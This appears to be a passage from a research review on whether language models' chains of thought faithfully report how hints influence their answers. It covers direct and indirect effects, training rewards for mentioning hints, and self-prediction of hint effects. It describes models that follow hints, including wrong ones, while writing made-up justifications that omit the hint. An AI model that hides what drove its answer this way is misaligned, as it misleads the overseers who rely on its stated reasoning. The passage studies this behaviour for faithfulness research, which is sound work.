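For a professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero in all three small models on all three question sets, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata that stated the answer, while the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. In Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, meaning that the reasoning the model wrote with the hint present made the hinted answer less likely.

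These results show that reasoning can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint, as Macar and colleagues also found. They don't show that the reasoning describes how the model arrived at its answer, because a rationalisation can also persuade a model that hasn't seen the hint. If the chain states its conclusion, the model could simply copy it, as Liu's models copied the last written number. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a chain can omit the hint and still be faithful, but an indirect effect doesn't prove that it is.

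### Training models to report a hint's effect

Training can make models mention hints more often. *CRoS* (2026) describes a training reward based on how the reasoning affects the answer. In its published examples, the trained model mentions the hint, while models trained in other ways make up a justification for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. But the model trained with this reward still switches from a correct answer to the hinted wrong one.

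*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports changes to training that made models mention the hint more often and follow wrong hints less. In its arithmetic task, 75% of the training hints were correct, so a model could score about 75% just by following them.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked whether a model could learn to identify when a hint had changed its answer. They recorded Qwen3-8B's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "Hint: A" at the end. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what.

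On new questions, the trained copy of Qwen got the whole prediction right in 83.4% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, did so in 58.1%. Qwen without this training did so in only 8.9%, and it rarely predicted any change.

Li and colleagues attribute the trained copy's advantage over Llama to a model's privileged access to its own workings. A simpler possibility is that the copy could answer the question as if the hint weren't there and compare the result with the hinted answer. It would do this better than Llama because its knowledge and mistakes are nearly the same as the original Qwen's. The experiment also covered only answers given without a chain of thought. Even a correct report would show only that the hint changed the answer, not whether the model had copied the hint or reasoned its way to the answer.
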